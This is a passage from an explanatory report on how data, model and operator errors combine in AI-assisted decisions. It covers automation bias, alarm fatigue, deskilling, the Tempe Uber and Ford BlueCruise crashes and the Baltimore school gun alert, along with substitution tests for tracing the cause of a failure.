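Suppose a doctor's initial answer differs from the AI's advice in 50 cases. In 40 of them the doctor is wrong and the advice is correct, and the doctor switches in 30, so relative AI reliance is 75%. In the other 10 the doctor is right and the advice is wrong, and the doctor keeps the right answer in 4, so relative self-reliance is 40%. The switch fraction across all 50 cases is 72%, which combines 30 improvements with 6 new errors.

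These measures work only if people answer before they see the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that researchers know the person's own prediction, so that they can compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of the person's and the model's information. At work, people often see the output first, and having to answer before seeing it may make them think harder than they normally would.

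Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, doesn't need a first answer. It treats the operator as a detector of wrong outputs. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and *F* the share of right outputs that the operator rejects:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the operator tells wrong outputs from right ones. Bias, *c*, is positive for an operator inclined to accept outputs and negative for one inclined to reject them.

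A trusting doctor might reject 69% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.5 and a *c* of 0.25. A sceptical doctor might reject 84% and 31%, which gives the same *d*′ and a *c* of −0.25. The two are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. But if the model is wrong 20% of the time, the trusting doctor makes 81% correct decisions and the sceptical one 72%, because most outputs are right and the sceptical doctor rejects more of those. Nurse B, who rejects 20% of both kinds, has a *d*′ of zero.

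### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first. It can lead people to do something wrong because a system recommended it, or to do nothing because a system raised no alarm. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and one in ten cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

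In the laboratory, wrong AI suggestions can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice. A real product would probably not be wrong on 30% of cases after a perfect start.

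Language models have the same effect on doctors who know that the models make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in it had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

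Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three of six cases with planted errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

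A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI may have made it without the AI's help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions every time, but the doctors could see them in only some consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the product.

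There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against doctors simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison didn't isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

### Alarm fatigue

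Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after many false ones. Automation bias, by contrast, is encouraged by a history of correct outputs. A nurse can show both by ignoring a monitor's frequent alarms and taking its silence as proof that a patient is stable.

Lack of time is one reason nurses leave alarms unanswered. In the earlier table for 10,000 eCARTv5 scores, a threshold of 93 gave 576 alarms, 52 of them true. At five minutes each, answering them all would take 48 hours. A threshold of 97 gave 272 alarms, 39 of them true, which would take about 23 hours. Suppose nurses answer 90% of alarms at the higher threshold but only 60% at the lower one. They would then reach about 35 deteriorating patients with the threshold at 97 and 31 with it at 93, even though the lower threshold detects more of them.

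Written advice can similarly wear out users' attention. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a language-model assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. Clinicians ignored many recommendations that would have helped, and in interviews for a parallel study they said that unsuitable responses had made them lose confidence in the tool. Such interviews can't establish how many good recommendations they would have followed without the bad ones.

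Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable. If ten alarms in eleven are false and another patient needs urgent help, a nurse may be right to finish treating that patient first. The nurse makes an operator mistake by dismissing a true alarm that a quick look would have confirmed. Retraining nurses to answer every alarm doesn't reduce the number of false ones, so it is better to work on the threshold and the model first.

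People also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to alarms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists confidence in one's own ability and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to see a system's advice as inferior. *Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimate their own competence can rely less appropriately on an AI system because they see no reason to change a wrong answer.

### Loss of skill

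Besides automation bias and alarm fatigue, which affect how operators respond to an output, operators can lose the skill to work without the system. Detecting this loss requires switching the system off. The loss also makes over-reliance harder to correct, because a doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided can't tell when the software has missed one.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, 795 before its introduction and 648 after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the number of patients, the true fall could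 be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compared two periods and didn't randomise anyone, so anything else that changed could also explain the fall. Doctors may have been busier in the later period, and the patients examined without the software may have been different once it was available. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones (invented rates). The share of high-risk patients would then have to drop from 42% to 12% to produce the whole fall. That is a big change, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. The study didn't follow doctors for years, so we don't know whether the loss might fade or grow.

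Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite for beginners. Doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. Only six doctors took part, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result. Both findings could be true if the software helps beginners learn what growths look like but lets experienced doctors search less carefully.

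*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, describes the evidence on both learning and loss of skill as scarce, and notes that recent studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on whether the software improves detection. Some loss of skill in colonoscopy is plausible but so far unproven. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without the software and then examine all of them without it.

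### People and AI combined

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This suggests that people don't reliably spot a model's errors, because if they did, the combination would do better than either alone. Combinations lost most in tasks that required a decision and tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

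This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor corrects 5 of its 10 errors. If the doctor also overrules 6% of the right answers, that adds about 5 errors and cancels the gain. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule.

Later trials with language models mostly fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. These physicians scored only 2 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, and its score was 16 points higher than that of the conventional-resources group. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found a larger benefit. Clinicians included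 the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of difficult kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

In the nephrology trial, clinicians rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which suggests that most of the 20-point gap came from rejecting good advice. The trial in Pakistan showed the reverse, probably because the researchers planted serious errors in half of one group's cases. Trials with planted errors measure how people respond to errors, but the harm in practice also depends on how often errors occur.

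The workflow seemed to matter in work by Everett and colleagues, cited in the nephrology trial. Physicians who worked through cases with an AI scored 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models found possible benefits that varied by task, with substantial uncertainty.

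These trials do not show that hospitals should let a model diagnose alone, because the model received a tidy written case that someone had prepared. On a ward, a person has to examine the patient and decide what to write down, and incomplete descriptions reduce a model's accuracy.

### "Normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack

An operator can also accept a correct output and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Reports to the FDA between 2015 and 2021 describe five people who used a consumer electrocardiogram (ECG) device while having a heart attack. The device, which detects several kinds of irregular heartbeat, reported "normal sinus rhythm". One person, who had a completely blocked artery, took this to mean that nothing was wrong and delayed seeking emergency care. Two others didn't delay, one may have, and the fifth report is unclear. One of those who called an ambulance wrote that the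 "device said everything was fine with my heart".

The readings may all have been right. Normal sinus rhythm means that the heartbeat starts in the usual place and is regular. A heart attack happens when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, and the rhythm can stay normal even then.

A "normal sinus rhythm" reading barely changes the risk of a heart attack. Suppose 10% of people with certain symptoms are having a heart attack, and the device reports a normal rhythm for 80% of those who are and 90% of those who are not (invented figures). Of 1,000 people with these symptoms, 80 with a heart attack and 810 without would see "normal sinus rhythm". The risk for someone who sees it is 80 ÷ 890, or about 9%, compared with 10% before the reading.

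The manufacturer attributed the cases to use error because the labelling states that the device doesn't detect heart attacks. That is correct under this classification, since the data and the prediction may both have been sound and the mistake was in how users interpreted the result. But someone with chest pain is unlikely to look for the instructions. A warning next to the result, telling anyone with symptoms to call an ambulance whatever the reading, would reach people when they need it.

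Professionals misapply outputs too. In another report, a user of insulin-dosing software gave a patient the recommended insulin without the carbohydrate that the software recommended with it. The dose was safe only with the carbohydrate, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

### The Baltimore County gun alert

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. He said they found only an empty crisp packet, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. Omnilert, software that searches the schools' camera images for guns, had raised a false alarm, but safety staff had cancelled it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

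Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the events. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. At 7:23, an officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

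Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner described the findings in November. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to reach safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds.

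The model made a prediction error, which human reviewers corrected within two minutes. The harm came later, because the correction didn't reach the principal in a form that was hard to miss. The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on, and the officers received a report of a person with a weapon rather than of a possible gun in an image that reviewers had already dismissed.

Under the school system's procedure, only the central safety office was supposed to call the police, and other staff received alerts to keep them informed. The principal broke this rule, but may not have known it well. Officials said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because the schools provided no attendance records.

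Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. If each had a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so would be 14%. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and training twice a year. The app would help most if a cancellation replaced the image, so that anyone who opened the alert would see that it was cancelled.

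Omnilert's maker attributed the alert to the lighting on the packet, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The student's family suspected racial bias, but WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general rejected this. According to The Banner, the inspector general's reason was that the software doesn't consider race. A model can make more errors for one racial group than another without using race as an input, so settling the question would require comparing false alarm rates across groups. The student's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no one can determine by checking the software.

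### Explanations, displayed confidence and training

Explanations should help people spot errors by giving them reasoning to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats gave gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

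But the formats also changed the model's answers. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with little explanation and 65% with the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which the model was equally correct in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison left out the cases in which the AI made the most difference, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The benefit of the explanation itself is therefore uncertain.

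Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses agreed with a wrong leading diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% in the other formats, even though such lists are meant to stop doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. They agreed about as often whether or not the explanation was correct, which suggests that many weren't using it to check the diagnosis. *From model failure to system harm* cites a larger study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations didn't significantly protect them.

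There is better evidence for showing operators how much confidence to place in the output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

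The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answers. This may work less well outside the trial, because other models may easily detect errors that a researcher planted but make the same errors that ChatGPT makes naturally. A green light on a wrong answer could then make over-reliance worse. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

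The trial in Pakistan showed that training alone isn't enough, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the harm. A course that only warns doctors about AI errors may make them reject more outputs of every kind, which changes *c* but not *d*′. Practice on cases with known answers, including some wrong outputs, gives people feedback on both kinds of mistake. With enough cases, it also lets a hospital calculate *d*′ for its own staff. If a doctor rejects seven of only ten wrong outputs, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

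## How errors from different sources combine

Errors from the four sources often depend on one another. For example, a doctor who rejects 70% of a model's wrong outputs in a training exercise may reject far fewer on the ward if the doctor and the model both work from the same faulty record. One part of a system can pass an error on, enlarge it or hide it, and an operator's mistake can end up in the training data for the next model.

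### Errors passed on, amplified and hidden

An error can pass unchanged from one part of a system to the next. According to officials, this happened when the Minab school's outdated classification entered the Maven software.

A part amplifies an error when its output changes proportionally more than its input. Body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a small percentage error in height causes roughly twice that percentage error in the index. If a nurse types 1.65 m instead of 1.75 m for a patient who weighs 70 kg, the height is 6% too low but the index is 12% too high. The index rises from 22.9 to 25.7, above the usual limit of 25, which puts the patient in the wrong weight category.

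Two errors can also hide each other. Suppose a monitor reads every blood pressure 10 points too low, and staff have mistakenly set the low-pressure alarm 10 points too low as well. The alarm sounds at the right time. Once an engineer recalibrates the monitor, the alarm sounds too late, and the recalibration appears to be the cause.

### Misses that the model and the operator share

Suppose a factory uses a model to find cracks in photographs of metal parts, and the model misses 50 cracks. If an inspector who checks the same photographs has an 80% chance of catching each of these, about 10 will get through.

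Now suppose that 15 of the 50 misses come from corrupted photographs, in which a software fault has pasted a copy of smooth metal over the crack. The inspector sees the same damaged pictures and catches only 10% of those cracks. The number that get through is:

(35 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.90) = 7 + 13.5 = 20.5

About 20 cracked parts leave the factory instead of 10, although the inspector is as good as before with sound photographs.

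Corrupted photographs limit how much a second inspector can help by looking at the same images. If both inspectors have the same catch rates and work independently, about 14 cracks (35 × 0.20² + 15 × 0.90²) still get through, compared with 2 if no photographs were corrupted. Giving the first inspector sound photographs from another camera would bring the number back to 10 without a second inspector.

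A model and an inspector can also miss the same defects when the data are sound. Hairline cracks are hard for both software and people to see, so an inspector who catches 80% of all cracks may catch a smaller share of the ones the model missed. Automation bias makes this worse if the inspector sees the model's output first. To find out how much protection the inspector adds, a factory should therefore measure the inspector's catch rate on cracks the model missed.

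### Feedback between operators and models

Operators' decisions often become the labels for scoring a model or training its replacement. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the model flags 70 of them. Doctors confirm all 70 and find 10 of the other 30 themselves. The records then show 80 cases, so the model seems to have caught 88% of cases when it really caught 70%. A new model trained on these records would learn that the 20 undiagnosed patients were healthy.

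Models can change people's judgement too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with AI systems amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to the systems' tendency to amplify biases and partly to how people perceive AI. If those people's later judgements became training data, the bias could grow again.

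A model that influences treatment changes the outcomes that developers use to judge it. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, imagine a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions and correctly treats a certain drug as a risk. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer patients need emergency care. A new model trained on the original prescriptions and the later outcomes would underestimate the drug's danger. Scotland has a real score of this kind, called SPARRA. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see version 3 and might act on it, which complicates replacing it with version 4.

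Repeatedly updating a model can make its scores swing back and forth. Suppose certain patients have a risk of 30% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat anyone with a score above 20%. The first model predicts 30% for these patients, so doctors treat them and their risk falls to 10%. The second model, trained on these results, predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating them, and the third model predicts 30% again.

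Liley and colleagues prove that this can also happen when doctors respond more gradually. Let *h*(ρ) be the patients' actual risk when doctors act on a score of ρ. Each new score is then *h* of the previous one:

new score = *h*(old score)

A higher score prompts more treatment, so *h* falls as ρ rises, and at one balance point the score equals the risk it produces. If raising the score by one percentage point from that balance point lowers the actual risk by one point or more, the scores never settle unless they start there. If the response is weaker, the scores can settle, but they then give the risk of patients whose doctors are already acting on the score, so a doctor who stopped treatment because of a low score would be making a mistake. The proof assumes that each model fits its data perfectly and ignores data from earlier periods.

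Feedback can even reverse the meaning of a good test result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can cause harm while still separating high-risk from low-risk patients well, and that worse separation may be a sign of benefit. Suppose a model rates 50 patients as being at high risk of dying and 50 at low risk. If doctors ignore the model, 60% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group die. The table shows what happens if doctors change the treatment of the high-risk group (all figures are invented).

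| Doctors' response to a high score | Deaths in the high-risk group | Total deaths | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 of 50 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Stop treatment as hopeless | 40 of 50 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Treat more intensively | 15 of 50 | 25 | 0.57 |

The model looks best when its use kills ten more patients and worst when it saves fifteen.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data from patients whose doctors didn't use the model. Analysts could instead try to correct for the doctors' actions, but recording those actions is impractical in most UK healthcare settings. Withholding the model's score from some patients avoids this problem, but those patients lose any benefit the score would have brought them.

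### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car reported no sensor faults and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The table shows how the software interpreted what it detected.

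| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
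| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software briefly mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. It amplified this prediction error, which need not have been dangerous, by discarding an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Because the software repeatedly treated her as a new object, it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

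When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently, and relied on the human operator to take over in a real emergency. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. It no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

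The delay caused harm in combination with other limits. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced this only to about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, braking at the same moment would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph.

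The operator was alone in the car, and a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it, too late to do more than start steering away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber's braking delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road, but operators find it harder to keep watching when a system rarely fails. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in such systems. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

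Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, all of which it traced to the company's safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

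### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people died. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign that either the cars or their drivers braked or steered before impact.

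Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for cars. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, required high confidence from combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the combined system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact but didn't brake. The NTSB thinks the detection came from radar alone, since the camera had found no threat.

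Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a radar and a camera each independently miss 10% of hazards, a car that brakes when either detects a hazard misses 1%, while a car that brakes only when both do misses 19%.

BlueCruise also used a camera to monitor the driver, but it gave a warning only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. The San Antonio driver, who was checking navigation directions, looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds. In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking ahead for all five, though she was probably using a phone held in front of her. She was also impaired by alcohol and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation.

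Both crashes happened at night on roads where drivers don't expect to find a stopped car. The NTSB notes in its analysis of the San Antonio crash that it is hard to recognise quickly that a car ahead is stationary. Ford said it wouldn't expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. The same conditions therefore made both the driver and the car less reliable.

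### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, the psychologist who classified slips and lapses, also devised the Swiss cheese model, the best-known account of how failures combine. Each defence against an accident is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The model explains why most errors do no harm and why investigators usually find several errors behind an accident. It also highlights what Reason called latent conditions, which are earlier decisions that leave a hole open for months, such as Uber's removal of the second operator.

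A common criticism of the Swiss cheese model is that its separate slices suggest that defences fail independently. Suppose three defences each fail in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in an average of 1 in 1,000 cases. If a shared cause disables all three in 2% of cases, they fail together in at least 20 in 1,000, even though each still fails 10% of the time when tested alone.

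In Reason's theory, one latent condition, such as poor management, can weaken several defences. But the picture doesn't show these shared causes, so someone who uses it to count defences may overestimate a system's safety. In Tempe, the braking delay depended on the operator's attention, so her distraction weakened two defences at once.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car. It also installed cameras that send an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber changed the frequency of its radars, which let Volvo's emergency braking stay on during tests. The Volvo braking is the most independent of these defences because it doesn't rely on Uber's object classifications or on anyone's attention.

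## Finding which source caused a failure

Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with the emergency braking switched on. This was a substitution test, which replaces one part of a system to see whether the failure disappears. In other failures, investigators can replace the data, the model or the operator's action in the same way, if someone kept the right records.

### Preserving the evidence

An investigator needs the input, the model version, the settings, the output, and a record of what people did and when. The input has to be the one the model received at the time, because staff may change the stored record afterwards, as they probably did in the eCARTv5 study. The settings include alarm thresholds, prompts and permissions. The record of human action should include what was on the screen, since a nurse can't respond to an alarm that the software never displayed.

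*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a separate log for each component of an agent, so investigators can see what a filter or a second model contributed. The logs should include the web pages and other outside information the model read. The logs may contain personal data, so a company may have to redact them before sharing.

Many logs record what an agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failed runs recorded this way and judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with complete records. A language model that searched these records found the faulty step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs.

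### Reproducing the failure

Investigators should rerun the case before changing anything. If the unchanged case now succeeds, a later success with a corrected part is weak evidence that the part caused the failure. They should also check the test used to detect the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the computing environment before attributing a failure to the agent, because a check that crashes or runs out of time can make correct work look wrong.

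Randomness makes exact replay difficult. Software usually draws random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and a replay must restart at the position the original run had reached. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program, not a language model, continued from each state. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

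The saved states left out the position in the random sequence. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies only with one another or checked only the final result, which was the same every time.

Whether a failure counts as reproduced also depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded commands from 71 failed runs of an older agent. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each command raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were in messages about expiring login tokens. When they ignored the printed text, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. But a live agent might have reacted to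 the different text, so ignoring it isn't always safe.

Companies that rent a model over the internet often can't control its randomness, but they can run the unchanged case many times and use its success rate as a baseline.

### Substitution tests

The tests replace one part at a time and leave the others as they were.

| Part replaced | Test | Meaning if the failure disappears | Main difficulty |
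|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Rerun the same model on corrected input | The model and the operator could have handled this case with sound data | Nobody may know the correct value |
| Model | Use a better model, or insert the right answer | A better output would have been enough, even with these data and this operator | The right answer may be unknown or disputed |
| Operator | Replace a setting, instruction or response with the correct one | A correct action would have prevented the failure despite the other parts | People can't be rerun like software |

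Investigators can sometimes work around a missing ground truth. If nobody knows a patient's true heart rate at 3 a.m., they can run the model with every plausible value, say from 90 to 130 beats per minute. If none of them triggers an alarm, correcting the heart rate alone wouldn't have helped. If only values above 115 trigger the alarm, the test can't show whether the true rate would have triggered it.

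When outputs are random, one successful rerun is weak evidence that a correction fixed the failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of reruns with nothing changed. One success after someone corrects a file could easily be luck, but five successes in five reruns would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵) if the correction had no effect.

Human behaviour is harder to hold constant, because a nurse's recorded action was a response to the original output. If corrected data would have triggered 50 more true alarms, and nurses answer 80% of alarms, then 40 more patients would have received help. Over several months, the response rate might change as nurses learn whether to trust the alarms. Asking the same nurse what she would have done is unreliable once she knows how the case ended. It is better to give the case to other nurses who don't know the outcome, though they will probably be less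 busy than she was.

A successful substitution doesn't prove that the original part was faulty. Epic's second sepsis model did better than the first on the same records, but the records may still have been poor, since a better model can partly make up for bad data. Investigators also need to test substitutions in combination, because replacing one faulty part may not prevent the failure if another is also faulty. If an old reading kept a patient's score below the threshold and a nurse had also muted the alarm, correcting either one alone would leave the patient without help.

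A correct component can make a system's output worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examined a system that captioned photographs in three stages. The first component listed the objects in the picture, the second wrote possible captions from that list, and the third chose the best one. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output, then ran the rest of the system. Correcting the object list improved the results by 18%, the written captions by 3% and the final choice by 27%. The designers had expected the object list to matter most.

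For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the system's list of objects wrongly included a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse. The captioning component gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead.

Substitution can also be done as a thought experiment, but its conclusion then depends on untested assumptions. Santoro argues that a person consulting the same outdated database would have made the same mistake about the school in Minab. This argument is a good reason to repair the database whoever chooses the targets, but it assumes that the person would have used only the database and worked at the same speed. An analyst with a day to examine each site might have looked at recent satellite images and noticed the school.

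### The Shapley calculation

Suppose a hospital finds 110 wrong outcomes in 1,000 cases and tests every combination of repairs (all figures are invented).

| Parts repaired | Wrong outcomes removed |
|---|---|
| Data | 42 |
| Model | 48 |
| Operator | 30 |
| Data and model | 72 |
| Data and operator | 72 |
| Model and operator | 66 |
| All three | 96 |

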